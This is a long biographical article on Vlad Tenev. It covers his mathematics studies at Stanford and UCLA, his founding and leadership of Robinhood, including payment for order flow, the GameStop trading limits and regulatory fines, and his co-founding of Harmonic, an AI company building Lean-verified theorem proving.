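# Vlad Tenev's career: mathematics, Robinhood and Harmonic

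## What mathematics did Tenev study, and why did Tenev leave it?

Vladimir (Vlad) Tenev is a Bulgarian-American businessman who trained as a mathematician. In 2013 he and Baiju Bhatt, a friend from university, founded Robinhood, a US brokerage that charges no commission on share trades. In 2023 he and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic, an AI company whose system writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. As of December 2026 he holds posts at both companies. Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Vlad Tenev*, lists him as chairman, chief executive and president of Robinhood Markets, and executive chairman of Harmonic. Before founding either company, he planned to become a professor of pure mathematics, and he got as far as the first year of a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

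### What a pure mathematician produces

Pure mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes and more abstract objects for their own sake. Pure mathematicians have to prove a claim by deducing it step by step from stated assumptions, whereas physicists can test a claim against measurements.

A short proof shows that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. An odd number is one more than a multiple of two, so any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1), a multiple of two. This proof covers infinitely many pairs, which nobody could do by trying examples, and a reader who doubts the conclusion can look for a step that fails. Achim emphasizes this ability to check the steps in The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with both Harmonic founders. He describes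 mathematics as breaking an understanding of the world into small logical steps that other people can verify.

Research proofs are much longer than this one, and mathematicians leave out steps that they expect an expert to fill in, so checking a proof can take other mathematicians months. The product is still a theorem with its proof, and a pure mathematician can work for a year without producing one.

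### From physics to mathematics at Stanford

Tenev came to Stanford to study physics. On The Cognitive Revolution, he traces his interest to two popular books. Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* was one of the first books he read through in English, and Brian Greene's *The Elegant Universe* was an early popular account of string theory, which proposes that particles are vibrations of tiny strings. He wanted to know what happened before the Big Bang, and whether the forces of nature began as a single force. Physicists had already found that electricity and magnetism are aspects of one force, and that this force and the weak nuclear force have a common origin, but gravity had proved harder to unify with the others.

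The physics department kept sending him to the mathematics department with these questions. General relativity, Einstein's theory, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Calculating with curvature requires differential geometry, which extends calculus from flat space to curved space. String theory requires much more mathematics. A student who wanted to understand either theory properly therefore had to study mathematics for years first.

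Tenev gives a second reason, more about temperament than prerequisites, on the music producer Rick Rubin's podcast Tetragrammaton (2026). He says Stanford's physics department mostly trained experimentalists, and experimental physics at the big colliders looked to him like an industrial project. He had loved the picture of physics as one person on a couch, perhaps with a chalkboard, putting all their mental energy into a new idea, and he saw mathematics as the purest form of that. The two reasons are compatible, though both are recollections from well over a decade later.

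Bhatt made the same switch at the same time. The two had met as physics students doing summer research on campus for "basically no money", as Tenev puts it in Sequoia Capital's *Robinhood ft. Vlad Tenev*. They became friends over problem sets. In Stanford eCorner's *Weathering a Storm [Entire Talk]* (2021), a recorded conversation with students, Tenev says both took graduate mathematics classes as undergraduates and that a three-unit class could require 20 hours of coursework a week. Bhatt was a year ahead and stayed on for a master's degree in mathematics.

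The most advanced work that Tenev is known to have done at Stanford was an honours thesis under Larry Guth, who was then starting an academic career and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tenev mentions the thesis in another podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About*, but doesn't give its title or subject. Guth's *Curriculum Vitae* doesn't identify it either, as the only undergraduate thesis student it lists was at the University of Toronto. According to the same document, Guth finished a doctorate at MIT in 2005, came to Stanford that year as a research fellow, was Szegő Assistant Professor from 2006 to 2008, and then left for Toronto. The thesis therefore dates from Guth's last years at Stanford, which were also Tenev's.

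Guth's papers from that period are mostly about how the lengths, areas and volumes of a curved shape constrain one another. One of them, from 2006, concerns what geometers call a systolic inequality, and the simplest case gives a fair idea of the field. Picture the surface of a doughnut. Some loops on it, for instance one that passes through the hole and back round the outside, cannot shrink to a point without leaving the surface. Let L be the length of the shortest such loop and A the area of the surface. Then, however anybody stretches or dents the doughnut,

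L² ≤ (2/√3) · A.

A doughnut surface on which every such loop is long must therefore have a large area. The mathematician Mikhail Gromov proved a similar result for spaces of any dimension, with volume in place of area. Guth's 2006 paper is about Gromov's estimate.

It is a reasonable guess that Tenev's thesis dealt with something like this, since he says that he was "really interested" in Guth's field and that Guth suggested looking at UCLA. The suggestion made mathematical sense because Terence Tao was at UCLA and Guth's work was moving towards problems that Tao had helped to pose. In 2010 Guth published a proof of the hardest remaining case of a conjecture by Jonathan Bennett, Anthony Carbery and Tao.

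### The job market of 2008

Tenev graduated in 2008 with a degree in mathematics and also looked for work outside universities. He applied to Google and for jobs as a derivatives trader, according to *Trade Winds*, a profile by Index Ventures, a venture capital firm that invested $500,000 in Robinhood in 2013. "Nobody wanted to hire me," Tenev told the firm.

In the profile, the background to this is the financial crisis, which can only be part of the explanation. The credit squeeze became a panic when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and by then Tenev was starting at UCLA. His own explanation is more convincing. He told students at Stanford eCorner that employers wanted to know whether he could code, and a pure mathematics major codes only a little. He remembers taking perhaps one programming course in his time at Stanford.

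Tenev most likely wanted an academic career and tried the job market alongside it. The page for Stanford eCorner's *From Pure Math to Entrepreneurship* (2021), a clip from the same talk, describes a plan to become a mathematics professor. Index Ventures puts the refusals from employers before his decision to return to school, which more or less implies that he went because nobody would hire him. But American doctoral programmes generally take applications in the winter before students start, so he had probably applied to UCLA before he finished at Stanford, and before some of the refusals. The refusals did leave him without a well-paid alternative to graduate school, and this mattered a year later.

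### A year at UCLA

The doctoral programme paid Tenev $18,000 a year. The main course he describes from that year is first-year graduate analysis, taught by Tao. Analysis is the rigorous theory that underlies calculus. It covers what it means for an infinite process to converge, which sets have a well-defined size, and which functions have an integral and why. Tao had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006, and works across number theory, combinatorics and several kinds of analysis. Tenev singles out that range as remarkable, since most mathematicians go deep in one narrow area.

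He also did some reading with Tao outside the course. Tao lent him a book for it and signed it, presumably so that Tenev would return it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Tenev says, without naming the book, that he kept it because of the signature. He says it sits on his shelf with other autographed first editions, and that he reminds Tao of this whenever they meet. Profiles of Tenev often say that he studied under Tao, which is accurate but refers to a first-year course and some guided reading, not research under Tao's supervision.

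Tenev's doubts also began in that first year. Someone gave him *A Mathematician's Survival Guide*, a book of advice on life in a university mathematics department. According to Index Ventures, it made him realize "that this was a job like any other job", with many duties besides research. On Tetragrammaton, he says he went into mathematics with "pure intentions" and found that he was signing up for a career whose practical side did not attract him.

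He already knew how hard it was to become an academic mathematician. In the 2021 talk he said that the top doctoral programmes have very few places (about eight a year at Harvard, he thought), that competition gets harder at each stage, and that people who get a permanent post do so in their thirties or forties. The reward is a contribution to knowledge that other people may one day teach. He presented this path to the students as a lesson in patience, and he plainly admired it. His complaint was about the profession, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he found the mathematics itself dull or had started to fail at it.

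### Bhatt's telephone call

Bhatt had meanwhile taken a job at a high-frequency trading firm in Marin County, north of San Francisco. Such firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Tenev says Lehman Brothers collapsed during his first month at UCLA and Bhatt's first month at the firm. Bhatt then phoned Tenev to suggest that the two friends start their own trading firm. He argued that prices were swinging wildly, trading was moving from people to machines, and they were both good at mathematics.

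Tenev thought it "kind of a crazy idea", but he liked the prospect of working with Bhatt again and was not enjoying graduate school much. He spent a summer in San Francisco writing trading strategies with Bhatt. The sources are imprecise about the dates. Sequoia Capital places the call about a month into the autumn term, while Index Ventures says Bhatt was already a few months into the job by then. Elsewhere, Tenev dates the start of the first business to 2009. If he completed one academic year, as he says, the summer in San Francisco was in 2009, and he acted on the idea some months after the call.

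Tenev took a leave of absence from the programme rather than resigning, so he could probably have returned. He and Bhatt rented a house in South San Francisco. He has said that he was giving up very little, because he had an $18,000 stipend rather than a comfortable job at Google. He never returned to the doctorate. The trading venture failed, but by then he had decided that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and he and Bhatt went on to start a second trading-software company and then Robinhood.

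Tenev has attributed his departure both to disappointment with academic life and to the wish to work with Bhatt, but his emphasis has varied with the occasion. When a student asked in 2021 why he had chosen business over academia, he said a big part of it was "just wanting to work with my friend again", and he did not criticise universities. He spoke much more about his disillusionment in his 2026 conversation with Rubin. Most of the evidence is Tenev's own memory, some of it told to firms that had invested in Robinhood, and a founder has some reason to present his departure as a calling. Still, his accounts don't contradict each other. He would probably have turned Bhatt down if he had been content as a doctoral student, but he might well have stayed another year if Bhatt hadn't called.

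### The question of the master's degree

Official biographies credit Tenev with a master's degree from UCLA, but he calls himself a dropout. On the Sequoia Capital podcast, he says he did only one year there and jokes that it is "amazing" to be able to go to graduate school and still claim to be a dropout. He answered "I dropped out, yeah" when Stripe co-founder John Collison asked him on the podcast Cheeky Pint whether he had dropped out of a PhD.

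These statements are compatible. Tenev dropped out of the PhD, and American doctoral students can often earn a master's degree on the way to a PhD or when they leave without one.

Tenev very probably has a master's degree in mathematics from UCLA. The best evidence comes from UCLA's own mathematics department, which invited Tenev to give its commencement address on 16 June 2019. In its report of the event, UCLA Math (2019) calls Tenev an alumnus and reprints a biography from the *UCLA College Magazine* that lists an M.S. in Mathematics at UCLA. The biography at Stanford Law School lists the same degree. Speakers commonly supply such biographies themselves, so this evidence is weaker than an entry in the university's records. But a mathematics department is very unlikely to print a false claim to one of its own degrees and invite the claimant to address more than 400 of its graduates.

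Some online profiles date Tenev's UCLA master's to 2008, which is almost certainly a mistake. Tenev finished at Stanford that year and started at UCLA in the autumn, which would leave a single term for the whole degree. The 2008 date may have been copied from the year of the Stanford degree or the year the doctorate began. Neither UCLA's page nor the Stanford biography gives a year. If UCLA awarded the master's for the one year of study that Tenev describes, the earliest plausible date is 2009.

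## How did Tenev build Robinhood, and how has it fared under Tenev?

### Two companies before Robinhood

Tenev and Bhatt founded their first company, Celeris, in 2010, according to Index Ventures. It built software for high-frequency trading, the field Bhatt was working in when he called Tenev at UCLA. Tenev says he worked on it whenever he wasn't eating or sleeping, but Celeris never succeeded commercially. After about a year, his friends and family were asking whether he had made the right decision, and he concluded that he needed a business with some revenue.

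In early 2011 the two dropped Celeris and started Chronos Research, which sold trading software to banks and hedge funds. In automated trading the first order to arrive usually gets the best price, so these firms pay for software that cuts fractions of a second from each step. Chronos took no outside investment and reached revenue of a few million dollars in about a year. Tenev gave it up after asking himself whether he would be proud of the company after 30 or 40 years. "Chronos didn't really do that for me," he said.

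Sources disagree on where this happened. According to Index Ventures, the founders rented their house in South San Francisco before Celeris and had moved to New York by the time of Chronos. Other profiles place Celeris in New York, and some say the pair returned to California later in 2011, which would mean Chronos spent only a few months in New York. Celeris may have started in one city and moved to the other. The date of the return is harder to settle, because Index Ventures says only that they were back in the San Francisco Bay Area by October 2013.

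### From a prediction app to a brokerage

Robinhood dates from April 2013. Its first version was a phone app where people discussed shares and predicted how they would trade, not a brokerage. Jan Hammer, a partner at Index Ventures, saw it over a video call and liked the design and the way early users took to it. He called the idea "stocks on mobile for millennials".

The founders then decided to let people trade, which was much harder to finance. A US brokerage needs a licence, and to get one it must show that it has enough capital. Many investors refused. The usual figure is 75, but accounts differ on whether that is how many rejected the idea or how many heard the pitch. The venture capitalist Tim Draper invested after the founders agreed to take no salary until the licence arrived. The first funding round closed in December 2013 at $3 million, with Index Ventures as the largest investor.

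Customers were easier to find. Thousands joined a waiting list the day the founders announced commission-free trading, 50,000 had joined within a month, and the list eventually reached nearly a million. The list helped in the next negotiation, in spring 2014, when Hammer agreed in a Palo Alto bar to a $13 million funding round. He remembers Tenev insisting that Robinhood would be worth "not just billions, but dozens of billions". The app appeared in Apple's App Store on 11 December 2014. Some histories call that a test release and date the full launch to March 2015.

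According to Hammer, Tenev worked with the engineers on the systems behind the app, while Bhatt worked with the designers on what customers saw. Tenev had barely programmed at Stanford, but he had spent several years building trading software by the time he took on this work.

### How a broker can charge no commission

Tenev argued that trading should be free because computers had already made it almost free for banks and hedge funds, while ordinary investors still paid about $10 a trade. That fee matters most to people with little money. In written evidence to Congress, *Testimony of Vladimir Tenev* (2021), Tenev put the median Robinhood account at about $240, and a $10 commission would take about 4% of that on every trade.

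Robinhood replaced commissions mainly with payment for order flow. It sends its customers' orders to market makers, firms that stand ready to buy or sell a share at any time and profit from the gap between their buying and selling prices. The market makers pay Robinhood for these orders because small investors seldom know anything about a share that the market maker doesn't, which makes them fairly safe to trade with.

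Here is an example with invented numbers. On the public exchanges, the best available price is $50.04 for a buyer and $50.00 for a seller. One Robinhood customer wants to buy 100 shares and another wants to sell 100. The market maker sells to the first at $50.03 and buys from the second at $50.01, so each customer does $1 better than on an exchange. The market maker makes $2 on the two trades. It pays Robinhood 25 cents for each order and keeps $1.50.

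If Robinhood asks for 75 cents an order, the market maker can still keep $1.50 by widening its prices to $50.035 and $50.005. Both customers still do better than they would on the exchange, but by 50 cents each instead of a dollar. The payment therefore gives a broker a reason to accept worse prices for its customers, who are unlikely to notice half a cent a share.

Tenev told Congress that Robinhood had negotiated the same rate with every market maker, so it had no reason to favour one over another. This addresses favouritism but not the size of the rate, which could still be high.

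On 17 December 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2020), the federal regulator of US securities markets, announced that Robinhood would pay $65 million to settle charges that it had misled customers. The SEC found that between 2015 and late 2018, Robinhood's explanations of how it made money left out payment for order flow, its largest source of revenue. From October 2018 to June 2019, its website also claimed that its prices matched or beat those of competitors, when they were actually worse, largely because Robinhood charged market makers unusually high rates. The SEC put the cost to customers at $34.1 million after subtracting the commissions they had saved. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

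Two months later, Tenev told Congress that customers had received more than $1 billion in "price improvement" in the first half of 2020. This doesn't contradict the SEC, because he was comparing Robinhood's prices with those on public exchanges, while the SEC was comparing them with other brokers' prices in an earlier period. In the example, the customers who gained 50 cents each got a better price than the exchange offered but could still have done better with another broker.

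Robinhood passed 4 million users in 2018, more than the established online broker E\*Trade had, and in 2019 Charles Schwab, TD Ameritrade and Fidelity dropped their commissions too. Tenev pointed out that Schwab and TD Ameritrade had been collecting payment for order flow on top of commissions, so Robinhood did not invent the practice, but it was new in doing so without charging a commission.

### GameStop

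The pandemic brought Robinhood millions of new customers, and its revenue nearly tripled in 2020 to almost $1 billion. Tenev and Bhatt had been co-chief executives from the start. In November 2020 Bhatt became chief creative officer, leaving Tenev as sole chief executive about ten weeks before the company's worst crisis.

In January 2021, small investors, many of them organizing on Reddit, bought shares in the video-game retailer GameStop. Several hedge funds had bet against the company by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. As the price rose, short sellers had to buy shares to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further. It rose 1,600% in January before it collapsed, according to MarketBeat's *Robinhood CEO defends actions in GameStop saga at hearing* (2021).

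At that time, the cash and shares in a purchase took two business days to change hands, or settle. A clearing house, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), guaranteed the trade until then. Suppose a customer buys a share for $300 on Monday, and by Wednesday it is worth $100. If the customer's broker has gone bust, the clearing house still owes the seller $300 and receives a share worth $100. To guard against such losses, it requires a deposit from each broker. The deposit grows with the broker's unsettled trades, the volatility of the shares, and the amount by which purchases exceed sales. Robinhood had cleared its own trades since 2018, so it had to pay these deposits itself, and it could not use its customers' cash to do so.

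Tenev gave Congress the NSCC's basic requirement for each day of that week:

| Date (2021) | Start of day | End of day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | $125 million | $202 million |
| 26 January | $291 million | $291 million |
| 27 January | $282 million | $690 million |
| 28 January | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 29 January | $354 million | $753 million |

The first demand on 28 January was much larger than the table shows. At 5:11 that morning, New York time, an automated notice told Robinhood that it needed about $3.7 billion on deposit. It had $696 million there, which left about $3 billion to find by 10:00. Nearly $1.3 billion of the total was the ordinary charge for risky unsettled trades. That charge was bigger than Robinhood's own regulatory capital, which triggered a penalty charge of more than $2.2 billion. (Tenev doesn't itemize the remaining $200 million or so.)

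Between 6:30 and 7:30, Robinhood's operations team decided to stop customers from buying GameStop and some other shares, 12 of them according to IR Magazine. Robinhood told the NSCC, which cut the penalty charge by more than half and then, shortly after 9:00, waived it for the day. The requirement fell to $1.4 billion, still about eleven times what it had been on Monday morning. Robinhood met it by depositing another $737 million.

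Robinhood still let customers sell GameStop because each sale offset one of the unsettled purchases that concerned the clearing house, while each new purchase added to them. A ban on selling would not have lowered the deposit, and it would have trapped customers in a stock that might crash at any moment. But shutting out a large group of buyers while leaving every holder free to sell was likely to push the price down. That hurt small investors who held the stock and helped the hedge funds that had bet against it.

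Critics in both parties and many customers concluded that this was the purpose, and accused Robinhood of protecting big institutions at the expense of small investors. Suspicion fell on Citadel, a hedge fund whose sister company, Citadel Securities, is a large market maker. Tenev appeared before Congress on 18 February with Citadel's chief executive, Kenneth Griffin, and Gabriel Plotkin of the hedge fund Melvin Capital (House Financial Services Committee, 2021). Tenev apologized to customers but called the allegation "absolutely false and market-distorting rhetoric". He said that Robinhood had set the limits only to meet the deposit requirement, that other brokers had imposed similar ones, and that Robinhood's order-flow deals were with market makers, not hedge funds.

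On collusion, Tenev's argument is much stronger than his critics'. The demand for $3 billion came before the decision to stop customers from buying and is enough to explain it. A federal court in Miami dismissed a class action alleging a conspiracy with Citadel Securities, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024.

A less dramatic criticism, but one that is harder to answer, is that Robinhood invited millions of people to trade without having enough capital to support their orders in a frenzy. Tenev told Congress that Robinhood had met the SEC's capital rules throughout. He blamed the two-day settlement period, which he wanted to replace with immediate settlement. (US markets moved to one day in 2024.) Faster settlement would have reduced the deposit, but Robinhood raised $3.4 billion from investors in about four days once it had to, which suggests that it could have held more capital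 beforehand.

### The record FINRA penalty

The next penalty, in June 2021, was for how Robinhood had treated customers during its years of rapid growth. FINRA, which regulates US brokers under the SEC's oversight, fined it $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution. This was the largest financial penalty FINRA had ever imposed.

Some of the findings concerned systems that Tenev had overseen from the beginning. On 2 and 3 March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, the website and app went down and customers could not reach their accounts. Robinhood didn't use its emergency plan, because it covered only events that affected the firm's physical premises. Software that Robinhood called "option account approval bots" let thousands of customers trade options, which are riskier than shares, even though they didn't meet the firm's own criteria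 or had given answers that should have raised doubts.

FINRA also found that Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information about basic matters, including how much cash they had. One customer, who had turned off borrowing in his account, took his own life in June 2020 after the app showed him an inaccurate negative cash balance. He left a note saying he did not understand how he could have borrowed. Robinhood also failed to report tens of thousands of written complaints. It accepted the findings without admitting or denying the charges.

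A later case suggests that some of the problems continued. In March 2025 FINRA fined two Robinhood subsidiaries $26 million for violations that included failing to respond to warning signs of misconduct, and ordered one of them to pay customers $3.75 million.

### Flotation, slump and recovery

Robinhood went public on the Nasdaq on 29 July 2021 at $38 a share, valuing it at about $32 billion. It had expanded as if the boom would last, growing from about 700 employees in 2019 to nearly 4,000 at the end of 2021. Then interest rates rose and customers traded less. Revenue in the first quarter of 2022 was 43% lower than a year before. The shares fell to a low of under $7, according to Roberts and Royle (2024) in *The education of Robinhood’s Vlad Tenev*, published in Fortune.

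Robinhood cut 9% of its staff in April 2022 and 23% in August, more than 1,000 people in all. It cut about 150 more in 2023. Index Ventures quotes Tenev as calling the 2022 cuts "excruciating" but very good for the company in the long run. He also shifted Robinhood's focus from the first-time investors it was known for to experienced people who trade often, because they brought in most of the business.

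During this period Tenev held quarterly meetings at which he imagined that a veteran executive had replaced him. He told Fortune that a newcomer doesn't have to be consistent with past decisions, and that the exercise showed him what he was holding on to. Tenev faced little real risk of being replaced. He owns about 5.4% of Robinhood but has 26.1% of the votes, because the founders' shares carry extra votes. Bhatt owns 6.8% of the company and has 32.0% of the votes. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the two together.

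Bhatt still has a larger stake in Robinhood than Tenev, although he gave up his executive post in March 2024 to start a space-based solar power company, now called Cowboy Space Corporation. He kept his seat on Robinhood's board at the time. Tenev is now Robinhood's chairman, president and chief executive, and also has a post at Harmonic. Stanford Law School says he holds three securities-industry licences. In 2021 he told Congress that executives of the parent company did not need to register with FINRA.

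Robinhood was profitable by 2024, and in September 2025 it joined the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. For the third quarter of 2025, Robinhood (2025) reported that revenue had doubled in a year to $1.27 billion. It made $1.88 billion in profit in 2025.

Growth has since slowed. Profit for the third quarter of 2026 fell to $476 million from $556 million a year earlier, according to KSL's *Robinhood's quarterly profit falls as softer crypto activity outweighs robust trading*. Revenue rose 12% to a record $1.424 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026). But costs rose faster, and Robinhood booked $67 million in paper losses, mostly on a fund it runs.

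The mix of revenue changed more than the total. Income from cryptocurrency trading fell 55% to $120 million, a drop of nearly $150 million. Event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens, such as a candidate winning an election, brought in $173 million, more than six times as much as a year before and almost enough of an increase to offset the fall in cryptocurrency income. Options remained the largest source of trading revenue, at $399 million, while ordinary shares, Robinhood's original product, brought in $121 million. According to SmartArena's *Robinhood* (2026), the company's shares slipped to about $90 after the results. That was still more than twice the flotation price.

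## How did Tenev come to AI theorem proving?

Tenev and Tudor Achim founded Harmonic in 2023, about fourteen years after Tenev left UCLA and while he was running Robinhood. Most of what is known about the founding comes from interviews the two men gave between 2024 and 2026, when Harmonic already had investors. The decision had turned out well by then, and they may have made their reasons sound neater than they were.

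One source, Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026), puts Harmonic's launch in 2024, "with backing from" Tenev. This is probably either a mistake or a reference to the year the company became widely known, since Achim dates the start to 2023, and The Information reported in 2024 that he and Tenev had co-founded Harmonic the year before.

### Tudor Achim

Achim earned a computer science degree from Carnegie Mellon University, according to SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley. He then worked on machine learning at the question-and-answer site Quora and began a doctorate at Stanford. Gabriele recounts in *How a 20-Person Startup Won Gold at the Math Olympiad* (2026) that Achim dropped out and co-founded Helm.ai, a self-driving company, where he was chief technology officer. Tenev, Harmonic's other founder, had also dropped out of a PhD.

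Some of Achim's research was closer to theorem proving than his work on cars. The publications on his web page include a 2018 paper on a puzzle known as k-SAT. The puzzle gives a long list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver has to set each letter to true or false so that all the conditions hold. A solution can take an enormous search to find but is quick to check. The same is true of proofs written in a language that a computer can check.

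In the Sequoia Capital interview, Achim says he and a close friend were discussing reinforcement learning for theorem proving in 2015 and 2016. In reinforcement learning, an AI system makes many attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to repeat what succeeded. Achim doesn't name the friend, who was presumably not Tenev, since Tenev was also in the interview.

### How the founders came together

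In their two long joint interviews, neither Tenev nor Achim says how they met or who proposed the company. In *Solving the AI Reasoning Gap*, Hammer, whose firm invested in both Robinhood and Harmonic, says only that they "came together in 2023". Both had become fascinated by the idea of using AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Gabriele's interview with Achim has a segment on how Achim and Tenev discovered that they shared "the same impossible dream", but the written notes don't identify who proposed the company either.

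Achim is the more likely source of the technical plan, because he had been thinking about it for seven or eight years. Tenev says on The Cognitive Revolution that he started playing with Lean, the language Harmonic uses for proofs, when he and Achim began planning the business. As a student, Tenev had barely used a computer for mathematics except to type up his work.

Tenev had kept in touch with mathematics. He still saw Tao, and when Harmonic was starting he asked a friend, a young mathematics professor at MIT, whether AI's effect on the field was worrying. The friend replied that mathematics had always changed. Tenev had also kept the interest in physics that first took him to Stanford. He told Sequoia Capital he would be very proud if Harmonic helped explain why the laws of physics exist.

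### Why they chose formal proofs

The founders had to decide early whether their AI would write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose or as formal proofs, in code that a computer can check. Achim describes the "founding thought experiment" that settled it. In 2023, AI models did high-school mathematics poorly, as they had done elementary-school mathematics a year earlier. He and Tenev imagined asking a model ten years later to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved. It might produce 100,000 pages, probably with a mistake somewhere, and no human could absorb the argument anyway, so the pages "might as well" go in the trash.

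A much smaller problem also shows why a correct answer is not enough. In The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don’t make stuff up?* (2024), Achim gave a puzzle to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system. If you collect the smallest number in each row of a 10-by-10 table and the largest in each column, can the largest of the small numbers be greater than the smallest of the large ones? Aristotle correctly answered no, but a chatbot could guess that answer.

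A proof shows that the result isn't luck. Any row and any column cross at one entry, which is at least as large as the smallest number in the row and no larger than the largest number in the column. So the smallest number in any row can't exceed the largest number in any column.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. He wanted a better tool for proving that software behaves as intended. More mathematicians then adopted it than anyone had expected, according to Tenev.

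Most programming languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text. A function has a type for each input and a type for its output. If a function should return a whole number but returns text, many languages reject it before it runs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement as a type. Anything of that type is a proof of the statement. For a theorem, the input types are the assumptions and the output type is the conclusion.

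Here is a complete Lean proof that if two whole numbers are equal, they are still equal after adding one to each:

```
theorem add_one_to_both (a b : Nat) (h : a = b) : a + 1 = b + 1 :=
  congrArg (fun x : Nat => x + 1) h
```

The first line is the theorem. Its inputs are two whole numbers, a and b (`Nat` is Lean's type for whole numbers from zero up), and h, a proof that a = b. Its output type is the statement a + 1 = b + 1.

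The second line is the proof, and it is a small program. `congrArg`, a function that comes with Lean, takes an operation and a proof that two things are equal, and returns a proof that they remain equal after the operation. The operation here is adding one, so the program returns a proof of a + 1 = b + 1. That matches the output type, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the output type in the first line were a + 1 = b + 2, the program would still return a proof of a + 1 = b + 1, and Lean would report a type mismatch.

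Longer proofs work the same way but have many more steps. Achim compares a theorem to the claim that a chess game can get from one position to another. The proof is a list of moves, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each move follows the rules.

Tenev mentions that this can still go wrong if the kernel has a bug or if someone states the theorem incorrectly. The second problem is more common. If a mathematician means to make a claim about all whole numbers but accidentally types one about even numbers, Lean will certify the wrong theorem.

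### What mathlib added

Research proofs would be impractically long if every step had to be proved from Lean's basic rules. Thousands of mathematicians and students, by Tenev's estimate, have therefore built mathlib, a free library of theorems already proved in Lean. Anyone writing a new proof can use a mathlib theorem as a single step, as the example uses `congrArg`. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it cited a theorem in mathlib.

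The library's growth mattered because a proof that needs calculus no longer has to construct calculus first. Achim says that 20 years ago formal proof was confined to logic and a few other areas. Its best-known success was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

But mathlib didn't give Harmonic everything it needed. Tenev said in 2024 that it had very little geometry. Achim said that it contains very general, compact proofs of advanced theorems, which are poor examples for a system learning to solve problems.

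### Why 2023

Achim explains the timing by going back to those conversations in 2015 and 2016. AI systems were then learning to play Go, where a player chooses among at most 361 points on a board. The next step in a proof can be almost anything, and he knew of no good system for choosing from unlimited options. Language models removed this obstacle because they write text piece by piece, so they can propose any step a person could type.

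Tenev gives more weight to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. He distinguishes mathematicians who have one very original idea every five or ten years from those who read widely and quickly apply known tricks to new problems. GPT-4 could already do part of the second group's work well, because it was good at finding the relevant result in a large literature. This is a sensible reason to expect AI to be useful in mathematics, though proving a new theorem is much harder than finding a relevant one.

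The other reason was Lean. Achim dates the official release of Lean 4 to September 2023, and Tenev says Harmonic launched around that month. Tenev also says that GPT-4 "had just come out when we started". Both statements about the timing can be right if the founders began planning in the spring and launched in the autumn. Tenev calls the previous version, Lean 3, essentially beta software, which is a little harsh, as mathematicians had already built much of mathlib in it.

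Other researchers saw that language models and formal proof could work together before Tenev and Achim did, although Tenev says the two were "just the first to see" it. In February 2023, before GPT-4 came out, Quanta Magazine (2023) described research that Yuhuai Wu of Google had co-written on teaching a language model to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. Harmonic may still have been early in building a company around the combination.

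### Training with a checker

Lean also offered a way to train the AI. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and for most kinds of writing a person or another AI has to supply it, slowly or unreliably. Lean can check a proof automatically, however confidently it is worded. Harmonic's system attempts many problems, which generates new training data. Achim says this is the main source of data, since the proofs in mathlib are not very applicable to problem solving.

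He cautions that Lean shows whether a proof is correct, but not whether the system is getting closer to one. It rejects a proof missing only one idea just as it rejects nonsense. If a system can solve a problem in one attempt out of ten, a thousand attempts will produce about a hundred correct proofs to learn from. If its chance on a harder problem is one in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce none, and the system will learn nothing about which failures were promising.

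Harmonic therefore starts with simple problems and works up to harder ones. Tenev suggests measuring difficulty by the number of lines of Lean in the solution, and breaking hard problems into shorter pieces. Length is only a rough guide, because a one-line proof may use a mathlib theorem that was very hard to prove, and a short proof can be hard to find.

Achim says that a system can solve easy problems by brute force, which Lean will accept, but it then fails to learn the methods it needs for harder ones. Harmonic tries to favour proofs that will make future proofs easier to find. Lean checks the proofs, but the researchers still have to decide what the system should practise, and they rely partly on intuition to do so.

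### Does mathematical skill carry over?

Harmonic's founders also hoped that an AI trained on mathematics would become good at other things. Tenev's intuition is that it should, based on his own experience. When his classmates asked when they would ever use mathematics, their teacher said it would make them good at other subjects, and Tenev believed it. He expected business problems to be easy after abstract algebra exercises that took him ten hours a week, and says he was basically right. When he became an entrepreneur, he found code easy to pick up and could follow contracts although he was not a lawyer.

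This is weak evidence even about people. Tenev says he was good at mathematics from early childhood, so the same talent might have made code easy for him even if he had never studied algebra. He also had years of practice building trading software. And investors' podcasts seldom feature mathematics graduates who went into business and struggled to understand contracts. A fair test would compare equally able students who had studied different subjects.

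The step from people to machines is weaker still. Someone who studies algebra already understands language, money and what people usually want from a contract, while an AI trained only on Lean proofs would understand none of these. Harmonic sometimes starts with a model that has already learned from other data, but any skill that model shows with contracts might come from the earlier training. Achim has a better argument because it uses evidence about machines. He says that training AI on computer code improves its scores on reasoning tests, though he gives no figures, and the evidence concerns code rather than proofs.

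Later events count against the strongest version of the idea. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly six-problem contest for school students. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win a gold medal at the IMO would be able to do anything a human can. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now thinks Sanderson was right.

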